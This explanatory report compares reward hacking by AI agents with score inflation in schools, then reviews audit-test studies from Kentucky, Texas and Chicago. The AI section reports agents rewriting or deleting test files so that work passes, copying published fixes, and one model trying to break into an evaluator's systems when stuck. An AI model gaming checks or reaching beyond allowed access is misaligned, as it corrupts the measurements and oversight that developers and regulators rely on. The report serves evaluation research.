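# Telling gaming from genuine competence when AI models both exploit and solve tasks

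## What it means to pass by gaming and to pass by solving

Developers and outside evaluators measure what AI models can do by setting them tasks and checking the results, usually with software. Models sometimes pass the check without doing the work it is meant to test, by exploiting a weakness in the task or the checking. Researchers call this reward hacking or, more loosely, gaming or cheating. It is hard to deal with partly because a model may cheat on a task it could have done honestly, and may even cheat and solve the task in a single attempt.

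Suppose a program that counts the days between two dates gets leap years wrong. A model receives the program, a file of tests and an instruction to fix the fault. It first rewrites the tests so that they all pass whatever the program does, then finds the mistake in the leap-year rule and corrects it properly. When the evaluator runs the rewritten tests, they all pass, and the model gets its point. It is hard to say whether the model earned that point, because the fix is correct and would have passed the original tests, but the model would have scored the same with a wrong fix.

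Test editing does happen. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) examined three commercial coding agents and found that one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, deleted or modified the test file.

### The parts of an evaluation

On its own, a language model only takes in and returns text. To let it act, engineers wrap it in ordinary software called a harness, and the model and harness together make an agent. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the loop in which the agent runs. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model returns a request, such as to read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model returns a response that doesn't request a tool. An agent that can run commands can repair a program, but unless something prevents it, it can also search the machine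 for the answer or alter the files that will be used to grade it.

A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a defined standard of success, and a run is one recorded attempt at it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) calls the attempt a "trial" and the record a "transcript" or "trajectory". Evaluators usually collect several runs per task, because the same agent may succeed on one and fail on the next.

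The verifier is whatever decides whether a run passes. For coding tasks it is mostly a set of tests, short programs that feed inputs to the code and compare the results with the expected ones. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team explains how to produce such tasks in bulk. The team's software takes a past bug fix from a public project, restores the code to its state before the fix, and keeps the tests that came with the fix. The tests must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. This requirement removes useless tests, but the remaining ones may not match the instruction the agent receives. Some of the tests the team examined required a typo in the output. A verifier can therefore accept bad work (a false positive) or reject good work (a false negative).

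Evaluators use held-out tests, which the agent cannot see while it works, to check whether a solution generalises. If an agent makes the date program return stored answers for the three pairs of dates in the visible tests, the program will fail on a fourth pair. However, held-out tests would not reveal the edit in the opening example, because the fix there is correct and would pass them too.

This is because tests check only the final state of the code. Anthropic illustrates how the record of a run can differ from its result with a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. In the opening example, by contrast, the result is fine and the problem is in the record. Someone has to read the record to find it, and large evaluations produce far too many runs for people to read them all.

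Evaluators therefore use LLM judges, language models that read runs and label them. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the version used by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Several reviewer models receive the full run, a list of known kinds of cheating with examples, and information about the intended solution. Each returns its labels with a justification and a confidence from 1 to 10, and the system combines their scores. The reviewers can add a separate flag where cheating led directly to a successful solution, which distinguishes success due to cheating from a mere attempt. The judges also make mistakes, and Anthropic recommends calibrating them against human experts.

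### Proxy reward, true reward and the word "hack"

Verifiers are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, the verifier's verdict serves as a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The verdict is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is what the developers actually want, such as a program that counts days correctly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy as a lossy compression of the real goal, because outputs of very different quality can get the same score. For example, a flawed checker may give equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated one. Early in training, outputs with high proxy scores tend to be good, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that score well without being good. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that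 a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, put the problem in a form simple enough to check by hand. Each answer gets a verdict R, which is 1 if the verifier accepts it, and has a correctness value c, which is 1 if it is really right. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. The probability of acceptance is then

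p = p_G + p_H,

where p_G is the probability of a correct answer and p_H the probability of a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Suppose one model has p_G = 0.7 and p_H = 0.1, and another has p_G = 0.3 and p_H = 0.5. Both score 0.8. The training objective depends on p alone, so it does not favour the more competent model at all.

Moya and colleagues call an accepted wrong answer a hack. By that definition, the opening example contains no hack, because the fix was correct. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that an agent takes to reach its goal by a shortcut. By that definition, the edit to the test file is cheating, however good the fix is. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should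 measure and how the task is built, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement." The example could count either way under this definition, because the fix was correct but the edited tests could not show that it was.

Moya and colleagues study what training rewards, AISI studies what models do, and each definition suits its purpose. Rates from different kinds of study are not directly comparable, because the studies count different things.

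The term "reward hacking" is also ambiguous. A forum post titled *confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from cheating on a task set in a prompt, and argues that either can occur without the other. In a footnote to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR concedes that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations, but it still uses the term in the broad sense, as most people do.

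In that broad usage, an exploit is an action that raises the chance of passing by a route the task's designers did not intend or did not allow, and reward hacking is scoring well through exploits instead of by doing what the task was meant to require. A genuine solution must satisfy the task's real requirements and come from the ability the task is meant to test. A correct fix that the agent found on the internet satisfies the requirements but does not come from that ability. The leap-year run is a mixed run because it contains both an exploit and a correct solution. Its exploit was redundant because the model would have passed without it. If the fix had been wrong, the same edit would have been a needed exploit.

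### Conduct and ability

Whether a model cheated and whether it could do the task are separate questions, one about conduct and the other about ability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI behaviour in general, between propensities (what a system tends to do) and capabilities (what it can do). A pass does not settle either question. In each of the invented runs below, the agent is working on the leap-year fault under rules that forbid changing the tests or looking up the answer.

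| What the agent did | Verifier | Did it cheat? | Did it show the ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault and fixed it | Pass | No | Yes |
| Rewrote the tests and left the fault in place | Pass | Yes | No |
| Rewrote the tests, then found the fault and fixed it | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| Copied the published fix from the internet | Pass | Yes | No |
| Reproduced a fix that it remembered from training | Pass | No | Doubtful |

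The last row follows Gui's rules for sorting real runs, which count recall as honest work because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began. That seems right as a judgement on conduct, but it doesn't show whether the model could find the same kind of fault in code it had never seen.

A "no" in the final column does not mean that the agent is unable to solve the task. An agent that rewrites the tests and stops may have tried to fix the program and failed, or it may have taken the easy route first. Gui reports that models typically began with an honest attempt and went looking for the answer once that stalled. Where that pattern holds, an exploit is some evidence that the model was struggling, though the stalled attempt might have succeeded with more time.

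This makes it hard to correct a score for exploits. Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks once and passes 80, and a careful reader finds that 30 of those passes were exploits and 50 were genuine solutions. Removing the exploits gives a score of 50%, which assumes the agent could not have solved any of those 30 tasks, while keeping them gives 80%, which assumes it could have solved them all. Its real ability probably lies somewhere between, but these counts aren't enough to work out where. It could even be above 80%, if the agent cut honest work short in some failed runs to look for a shortcut. How often the agent tried to exploit a task is also unknown, because the failed runs may contain exploits that did not work.

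### Who needs which answer

People who rely on capability scores mainly need to know what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists among these people developers and regulators deciding whether a system is safe to release, and organisations deciding whether it can take over particular tasks. An inflated score misleads all of them, but a regulator concerned about dangerous skills should also worry about scores that are too low. A model that cheated on a hacking exercise may also have been able to complete it properly, and a zero for that run would hide the skill.

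For these readers the model's motives hardly matter. NIST's *Background* (2025), a companion page to Hamin and Edelman's, holds that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model knew or should have known that it did. It treats a model's willingness to break the spirit of an instruction as a separate and important issue. It adds that a comparison is unfair when only one of two equally able models uses a loophole, because this in effect penalises the model that kept to the task.

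Developers who train on test results need both answers for each run, because every verdict feeds back into the model and a false positive reinforces bad work. Even a perfect judgement of correctness would not be enough. *The Verification Horizon* points out that tests can establish that code passes, but not that the agent produced it by legitimate means. Rewarding the whole leap-year run encourages both the repair and the tampering, and withholding the reward discourages both. Moya and colleagues prove that a record of prompts, answers and verdicts, however complete, cannot in general reveal which accepted answers are wrong, so developers need some independent check of correctness as well as their training logs.

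A failed exploit matters as much as a successful one to anyone deciding whether to trust a model with real work, because both show how the model behaves. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The run could not measure the model's ability, but it showed something about how the model behaves when it is stuck. Such conduct matters more as exploits become more elaborate, a trend that Rogero describes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). It is less clear how much blame the conduct deserves. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying any intent to deceive, while METR reports that the models it tested showed awareness that users did not want such behaviour.

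Schools faced the ability half of this problem long before AI developers did. A pupil who drills on past papers may learn the patterns of one exam, the mathematics, or both, and a higher mark does not show which. Education researchers use the term "score inflation" for marks rising more than learning does, and they have spent decades working out how to measure it.

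## How school test scores rise faster than learning

A school test covers a small part of the domain, the testing specialists' term for all the knowledge and skill pupils are supposed to have learned. For eighth-grade mathematics, the domain might include arithmetic, measurement, plane geometry, basic algebra and statistics. The score matters mainly as a sign of how much of the domain a pupil has mastered, rather than as a record of which particular questions the pupil can answer. Daniel Koretz, who studies testing at Harvard, compared tests with political polls in Education Week (2008). A poll of a small sample can describe a whole electorate, as long as nobody campaigns only among the people in the sample.

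### Forty words

In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) uses an invented example to explain what goes wrong. A magazine publisher wants to hire interns with large vocabularies. The applicants know too many words to test every one, so the publisher picks 40. Words that nobody knows, like "siliculose", or that everybody knows, like "bath", wouldn't help compare applicants, so the publisher chooses words that only some of them know, such as "feckless". Swapping "feckless" for an equally hard word would change a few individual scores but not the average. This is ordinary measurement error, and choosing the words carefully keeps it small.

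Suppose someone gets hold of the list, stops every applicant on the way to the test and teaches them the 40 words. Most of them will score well, whatever their vocabulary, and those who paid attention to the lesson will beat those who didn't, even if they know fewer words overall. The scores still show who knows those 40 words, but they no longer reveal much about the rest of an applicant's vocabulary. The publisher will draw the wrong conclusion about who knows more words, although the 40 words are as good a selection as before. This is why Koretz insists that validity is a property of the inferences people draw from scores, not of the tests themselves.

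Score inflation is a rise in scores that is larger than the rise in mastery of the domain. If both are on the same scale,

inflation = rise in score − rise in mastery.

*Teaching to the Test?* (2001), by James Popham, an assessment specialist at UCLA, describes another vocabulary test, whose 25 questions represent a list of 500 words. A pupil who knows 300 of the words should get about 15 questions right, or 60%. If a teacher then drills the pupil on the 25 tested words, the pupil scores 100% but has learned only ten new words and now knows 310, or 62% of the list. The score has risen by 40 percentage points and mastery by 2, so 38 points of the gain are inflation. The ten words are still real learning, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole gain or to accept all of it.

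### What counts as test preparation

In *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (2001), Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton proposed sorting kinds of test preparation by their likely effect on the validity of score gains. Koretz distinguishes seven kinds in *Measuring Up*.

| Preparation | What it involves | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Working more effectively | Better curricula or teaching methods | Real gains |
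| Teaching more | More time spent on teaching | Real gains, up to a point |
| Working harder | More effort in school | Real gains, unless the load becomes excessive |
| Reallocation | Moving time and effort towards what the test covers | Real gains, inflation or both |
| Alignment | Matching tests and teaching to official standards | Real gains, inflation or both |
| Coaching | Practising small details of the test, many of them irrelevant to the subject | Mostly inflation or wasted time, but sometimes more accurate scores |
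| Cheating | Breaking the rules of the test | Inflation |

Reallocating teaching time is often sensible. If a test shows that pupils are weak at basic equations, their teachers should spend more time on equations. But scores become inflated when that time is taken from important material that the test leaves out. Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that aligning a test with what the authorities want pupils to know is not enough to prevent this. Even a perfectly aligned test is a sample, and teachers can still neglect whatever it omits.

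Coaching has a different effect. Pupils who learn to answer multiple-choice questions about equations by ruling out the wrong options get higher scores, but they can't solve the equations any better, and problems outside school don't come with options to rule out. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes a more specialised case from a preparation book for a Massachusetts test. Questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually had whole-number answers, so the book told pupils to memorise the common ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. Pupils who memorised them could answer those questions without being able to use the theorem.

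Some coaching, however, makes scores more accurate. Young children who have never filled in a machine-read answer sheet may lose marks for reasons unrelated to the subject. A few minutes of practice fixes that, and their scores rise to better reflect what they already know.

Koretz and Béguin express the difference between reallocation and coaching with two sets of weights. They treat a test as a collection of performance elements, which are all the things that affect either the score or the conclusion people draw from it. If πᵢ is performance on element i and the score is ζ = f(π), the element's effective test weight is

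λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ,

or how much the score moves when performance on that element improves slightly. Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the conclusion. An untested topic may have a high inference weight and a test weight of zero. Skill at eliminating wrong options has the opposite pattern, with some test weight and no inference weight.

In a hypothetical domain that is half algebra and half geometry, a test covers only the algebra. A class has mastered 60% of each subject. Its teacher moves time from geometry to algebra, and mastery of algebra rises to 80% while mastery of geometry falls to 50%. The test score rises 20 points, from 60 to 80, but mastery of the whole domain rises only 5, from 60% to 65%, so 15 points of the gain are inflation. The score of 80 is still a correct measure of the pupils' algebra. If the teacher then coaches them in eliminating wrong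 options and the score reaches 88, it overstates even their algebra. A test with more geometry would reveal the shift in teaching time, but it might not reveal the coaching if it were also multiple-choice.

A test that samples a small part of a subject works well before anyone prepares for it, because abilities tend to go together. Pupils who are good at algebra are usually good at geometry too, so a test of one helps predict performance in the other. Pressure to raise scores weakens this link, since pupils can then improve on the tested part without improving on the rest. Koretz and Béguin see this as a case of Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more open it becomes to corruption. Goodhart's law is closely related. How much high stakes are to blame is disputed, and *Source of Lake Wobegon* considers lax test security as a rival explanation.

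### Predictable tests and cloned questions

Teachers can focus on part of a domain only if they know which part will be tested. Koretz and Béguin therefore see the core of the problem as predictable recurrences, where tests repeat the same content and style of question year after year. Some of this repetition is unintentional, but test makers also have a good reason for it, since similar questions make results easier to compare across years. The Educational Testing Service, which produces many American examinations, developed templates for generating close variants of a question.

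A test's omissions can be just as predictable. Koretz and Béguin note that Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2010) found persistent gaps in how some US state tests covered the official standards. Teachers who notice such gaps can spend less time on the omitted standards. If they do, pupils should do better on frequently tested standards than on the rest. But that pattern alone would not prove that teachers had reallocated their time, because the most frequently tested standards may also be central material that pupils would have learned better anyway.

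Koretz and Béguin report a comparison that holds the content more nearly constant, using questions from an American graduate admissions test. Questions that matched earlier ones in both mathematical content and style were generally easier for candidates than questions that matched only in content. So part of what looked like mathematical skill depended on familiar presentation.

Popham tries to give teachers a usable distinction between curriculum-teaching, which teaches the knowledge or skill that the questions represent, and item-teaching, which teaches the questions themselves or near copies. If the test asks how many pears Gloria has left after eating 3 of her 14, a lesson about Joe's 14 bananas is item-teaching, because it changes only the name and the fruit.

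Popham's distinction between item-teaching and curriculum-teaching is useful for judging a lesson, but it doesn't settle whether a score is inflated. A teacher can avoid every cloned question, teach the tested topics well and still neglect the untested ones. Popham's first remedy is to make sure teachers understand the distinction, because he believes most would then give up item-teaching. He also wants policymakers to require that any high-stakes test they use come with a clear description of what it covers. Such descriptions should help teachers aim at the curriculum, but Koretz's argument about alignment suggests that narrow ones could encourage reallocation.

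Popham is also pessimistic about catching offenders. Teachers won't admit to item-teaching in surveys, they can leave incriminating worksheets out of any file they hand in, and they can teach a good lesson when the head teacher is watching. A sudden jump in scores is grounds for suspicion, but it can also come from better teaching, such as when a school finally teaches pupils who are new to English how to read the questions.

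### Training on the test task

AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks developers use to compare models, are samples in the same sense. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) draws the parallel with teaching to the test and warns that an influential benchmark may come to measure familiarity with its structure.

The counterpart of item-teaching in AI is contamination, when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. Paraphrased copies of test questions correspond to cloned questions. Developers can remove exact copies by matching text, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research showing that paraphrased ones get past such filters. Outsiders usually can't check whether a model was trained on test questions. Zhang et al., in *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, examined 30 models and found that only nine had either open training data or published figures on the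 overlap.

Developers may also prepare a model for a kind of test without using the test's actual questions. They can add question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They show that it can badly distort comparisons between models, though they do not regard it as malpractice.

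Their study covered 56 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, split into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. The benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of multistep mathematical reasoning. To compare old and new models fairly, they fitted the equation

A = α·max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε.

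Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used for the model's initial training, cₑ is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, r is the chance score and ε is noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power, which was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks and retested them. The advantage fell to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant.

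They also tested the reverse by giving extra training only to the older models, which opened gaps of about 9 and 22 points over copies of the same models without it. Training both groups further closed the gaps again.

The newer models' lead may not have been all inflation. The extra training for GSM8K used about 600,000 mathematics examples, enough that it could have taught a model some mathematics as well as the style of the test. In Koretz's terms, it may have combined "teaching more" with "coaching". So although the older models caught up after this training, they may have been worse at mathematics before it.

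A test of question format gives cleaner evidence of coaching. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no advantage under the usual method, in which the evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. When the researchers instead listed the possible answers and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Switching MMLU to the other method cut their lead from about 7 points to less than 1. Both formats required the same knowledge, so much of the newer models' apparent lead was skill at multiple choice. Koretz's pupils gained a very similar skill when they learned to eliminate wrong options.

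Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later used equal preparation as a method of evaluation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, they gave 61 models the same preparation for each of 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the preparation to 0.76 with it. They call a model's performance after preparation its potential, and they still recommend direct testing for anyone who wants to know how a model performs as it is.

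Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, avoid the need for a large set of training examples. They first train the model on one question with a known answer to introduce the format. They then train it on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding a response when it agrees with the majority of the model's attempts. To check that the model wasn't just adapting to those particular questions, they trained on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half, and the results were nearly the same.

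Developers had reported that specialised training improved one open mathematics model by an average of 27 percentage points. After Wang and Heckel prepared the original and specialised versions in this way, the gap almost disappeared. But some versions trained on the output of a stronger model kept a consistent lead, which suggests that part of their gain was real. Wang and Heckel also found that direct testing had underestimated general models on a benchmark of clinical diagnosis because the task was unfamiliar. Preparation made those scores more accurate, as a little coaching does for pupils unfamiliar with a machine-read answer sheet.

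### Cheating in the exam room

All of this preparation happens before the test. An agent that rewrites the test file or looks up a published fix during a run is doing something closer to altering the marks or smuggling in notes, which calls for a different remedy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task with altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an edge. The organisers did not ban it, and in time everyone trained that way. Equal preparation can make a comparison fair because each competitor still has to run the race. Giving every model the same way to rewrite the tests would also make the scores equal, but they would no longer show which models could do the task.

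The boundary between preparation and cheating is not always sharp. If a faulty verifier rewards exploits during training, a model may learn to cheat there and do the same in a later evaluation. Evaluators can usually keep a full record of an evaluation run, but a model's training data is often as hidden from them as Popham's erased chalkboards are from a head teacher.

The clearest difference between testing models and testing pupils is that evaluators can repeat a test on a model from the same starting state. A pupil who has sat a test remembers some of it, and nobody can erase that memory. A model's parameters are stored in a file, so evaluators can start as many fresh copies as they like. This let Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the same models as both the treated group and the control group, and let Zhang and colleagues produce 1,464 separately prepared models from 61 originals. Education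 researchers can compare similar groups of pupils, but they never see how the same pupil would have scored both with and without coaching.

When evaluators find an exploit, they can block the route it used and run the same model on the same tasks from the same starting point, which schools can't do with students. This report calls this a closed rerun. Evaluators still need several runs per task to estimate how often the model succeeds honestly.

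If a model was trained on near duplicates of the benchmark, however, a rerun does not remove the effect of that training, because every fresh copy of the model has had it too. Evaluators who suspect this kind of inflation, like schools, need a second test of the same domain that nobody has prepared for.

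## Audit tests in schools and what they found

Education researchers call this second test an audit test. Teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it because not much depends on the result. If pupils have learned more mathematics, their scores should rise on both tests. If they have mainly learned how to handle the first test, their scores on the audit test should rise less than their scores on the first, or not at all.

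As an audit test, American researchers most often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by samples of pupils across the country. Koretz and Béguin write that it is appealing because it covers each subject broadly, reflects some agreement about what schools should teach, and is rarely the target of test preparation. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover more of the subject than one pupil could in a sitting. But it tests only three grades, skips some years, and gives no scores for individual pupils or schools.

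### Comparing two gains

The main test and the audit test usually have different scales, so a rise of ten points on one may mean much more than ten points on the other. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, therefore divide each gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread:

g = (later mean − earlier mean) / standard deviation.

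The estimate of inflation is then

inflation ≈ g(main test) − g(audit test).

The audit gain stands in for the rise in mastery, which nobody can observe directly. Klein and colleagues avoid the more familiar percentage of pupils who pass, because it depends on where the pass mark is set and does not reflect changes among pupils far above or below it.

Suppose a state's average on its own test rises from 500 to 530, with a standard deviation of 60. The gain is 30/60 = 0.50 standard deviations. Over the same years, its average on NAEP, the audit test, rises from 240 to 246, with a standard deviation of 30, which is a gain of 0.20. The estimated inflation is 0.30, or three-fifths of the gain on the state test. The average pupil now performs as well as a pupil at about the 69th percentile did before, according to the state test, or at about the 58th, according to NAEP.

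This estimate rests on three assumptions:

- **Same domain.** Otherwise pupils may have made real progress on material that only the main test covers.
- **Equal effort.** A constant difference in effort does no harm. If pupils always score 0.1 standard deviations lower on the audit because nothing depends on it, the shortfall affects both years and drops out of the gain. If it grows from 0.1 to 0.2, it adds 0.1 to the apparent inflation.
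- **Comparable pupils.** If a state starts excusing weak pupils from the audit, the audit average rises without any learning, and the gap understates inflation.

The gap is also too small if teachers have started preparing pupils for the audit test.

### A district that went back to its old test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district published its schools' results on a commercial multiple-choice test. It had used one such test until 1986 and a different one since. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. Teachers there had not needed to prepare pupils for that test for four years.

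The scores are grade equivalents, which express performance in years and months of schooling. A score of 3.7 was the national average for third-graders tested in spring.

| Test | Median school's mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Old test in 1986, when it was the official test | 4.25 |
| New test in 1987, its first year | 3.7 |
| New test in 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test in 1990, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

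Scores fell when the new test arrived, partly because its national norms were harder, and then recovered. But on the old test, the median school was now about four months behind its 1986 result. Schools had been preparing for the old test in 1986, so the earlier score was probably inflated too, and the drop doesn't necessarily mean that pupils knew less mathematics than their predecessors.

Comparing the two 1990 scores is more informative. After the researchers put the old test on more recent norms, its median dropped to 3.7, about six months below the median on the official test. In five of the 36 schools the difference was a year or more. Among the roughly 750 pupils who took both tests, the median mathematics score was at the 67th percentile on the official test and the 51st on the old one.

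The reading results were less clear. The median school again scored four months lower on the old test than it had in 1986, but in 1990 it scored about the same on both tests. The official reading score had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

Pupils may have scored lower on the researchers' tests because they didn't care about them. To check this, a few weeks after the official test, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of it, with different questions of the same kind. This form also had no consequences, yet the scores were within one month of schooling or two percentile points of the official results. This is good evidence against a lack of motivation as the explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the pupils had just practised on the official test, which could have hidden some loss of effort.

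The old test may have covered different mathematics, but the researchers had also written an alternative test that matched the official one in content and used other formats, including open-ended questions. Because these formats were harder, they used pupils in two other districts to work out equivalent scores. After this adjustment, pupils still scored seven months lower on the alternative test in mathematics and three months lower in reading. They seem to have learned the material in a way that didn't carry over well to other kinds of question.

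### Kentucky and the problem of missing pupils

In the 1990s Kentucky reported large gains on its state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). In a 1998 RAND study, *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Barron examined whether the gains reflected real learning. Koretz and Béguin list it among the studies showing that score inflation can be very large.

Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, found that Kentucky teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. These teachers were fairly open about test preparation in general, although Popham expected teachers to hide item-teaching from surveys.

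Kentucky also shows how an audit can go wrong. Its average NAEP reading score for fourth-graders rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. Over the same period, the share of pupils excluded from the NAEP average rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the excluded pupils were weak readers, leaving them out might explain some of the 5.9-point gain.

Lauress Wise used Kentucky's state reading test to check the effect of the exclusions, since all of the state's fourth-graders were supposed to take it. Wise compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the test. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reported the conclusion that the gain was as large as first stated. The exclusions therefore had little effect, but only a second source of data on the same pupils could establish that.

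### The "Texas miracle"

Texas introduced its state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), in full in 1994. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the state judged teachers and head teachers partly by their pupils' results. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

Klein and colleagues compared these gains with those on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test but only 0.13 on NAEP, a difference of 0.18. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on the state test, up to 0.49, but only about 0.15 on NAEP, a difference of up to 0.34. The gap between black and white pupils' average scores was shrinking on the state test but growing slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP.

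Some of that apparent progress on inequality may have come from a ceiling effect. The state test was easy enough that some pupils got nearly everything right, which left the strongest little room to improve. But a ceiling would also hold down the overall gain on the state test, so the gap between the two tests would have been larger without it.

Some of the Texas gains were real. In fourth-grade mathematics, NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend. Scores on the state test rose much more, though over a slightly later period. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes a direct conflict between this study and another RAND report from the same year, which had found that Texas did well on NAEP once researchers allowed for its pupils' backgrounds. The two findings are compatible, because Texas could have had both good schools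 and inflated scores.

Critics can also argue that Texas taught different material from what NAEP covers. Klein and colleagues concede that the tests might not match exactly, and they quote the testing expert Robert Linn's warning that "divergence of trends does not prove that NAEP is right". But they doubt that reading and mathematics can differ so much between Texas and the rest of the country.

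In the early 2000s, an expert panel considering how to use NAEP to check state results concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests differed in format, difficulty and other respects. Koretz and Béguin argue that this treats the design of the state test as if it were what people want to know about. If pupils can solve equations only when there are options to choose from, the resulting gap is one of the problems the audit is meant to find, even though the formats differ. The objection about domains is much stronger when the audit leaves out content that the state had good reason to teach.

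Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state mathematics test tended to do well on an open-ended mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. Averaging scores by school normally strengthens such a relationship, because individual variations cancel out, but the correlation between school averages was only 0.02. Large differences in how much schools coached their pupils could produce this pattern, since a school's average would then depend on coaching as well as on its pupils' mathematical ability. The schools were not a representative sample, however, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

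### Chicago, where the stakes changed

Most of these studies compare tests after schools have been under pressure for years, but in Chicago scores can be compared before and after the pressure began. From 1996–97, pupils in grades three, six and eight had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils met national norms in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. Chicago had already used the Iowa test for years, and its pupils also took a state test that did not count towards these decisions.

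*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared Chicago with other large Midwestern cities that had no similar policy. The policy raised scores on the Iowa test by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. Chicago's scores on the state test kept rising, but no faster than before. Once Jacob allowed for existing trends and changes in the pupil population, the policy's effect on the state test appeared slightly negative.

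The state test was an imperfect audit. Jacob notes that schools may have treated it as the more important test before 1995, because newspapers compared schools' results on it every year and the district placed little emphasis on the Iowa test. If teachers later shifted their preparation to the Iowa test, inflation in the state scores may have fallen as inflation in the Iowa scores rose. The gap would then overstate how much the policy inflated the Iowa results.

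Jacob also looked at individual questions on a form of the Iowa test that Chicago used in 1994, 1996 and 1998. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, but by only 1.7 points on more complex ones such as estimation and problem-solving. It rose by nearly 5.7 points on computation with fractions, but did not rise on some kinds of word problem. The Iowa test emphasized computation more than the state test did, so this looks like reallocation. The pupils had become better at fractions, but their total score overstated their progress in mathematics as a whole.

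In reading, pupils improved about equally on all types of question, but they improved most on questions near the end of the test. Correct answers rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth of the test and by nearly 6.7 points in the last fifth. Jacob attributes this difference to greater effort by pupils who had previously given up partway through. Extra guessing could explain at most 10–15% of the gains.

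Pupils' effort complicates the idea of score inflation. Pupils who try harder get higher scores without having learned anything, and an audit test that they don't care about will show no gain. But if they used to give up early, their old scores were too low and the new ones may be more accurate. Some of Chicago's audit gap in reading may therefore come from better measurement.

### Whether lax security explains the gap

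Richard Phelps's *Source of Lake Wobegon* rejects the view that high stakes inflate scores through teaching to the test. The title refers to John Cannell's finding in the 1980s that almost every American state reported above-average results. Phelps blames lax test security, which lets teachers see questions early or cheat in other ways. He considers the evidence for the rival theory thin because much of it came from one unnamed district and unnamed tests.

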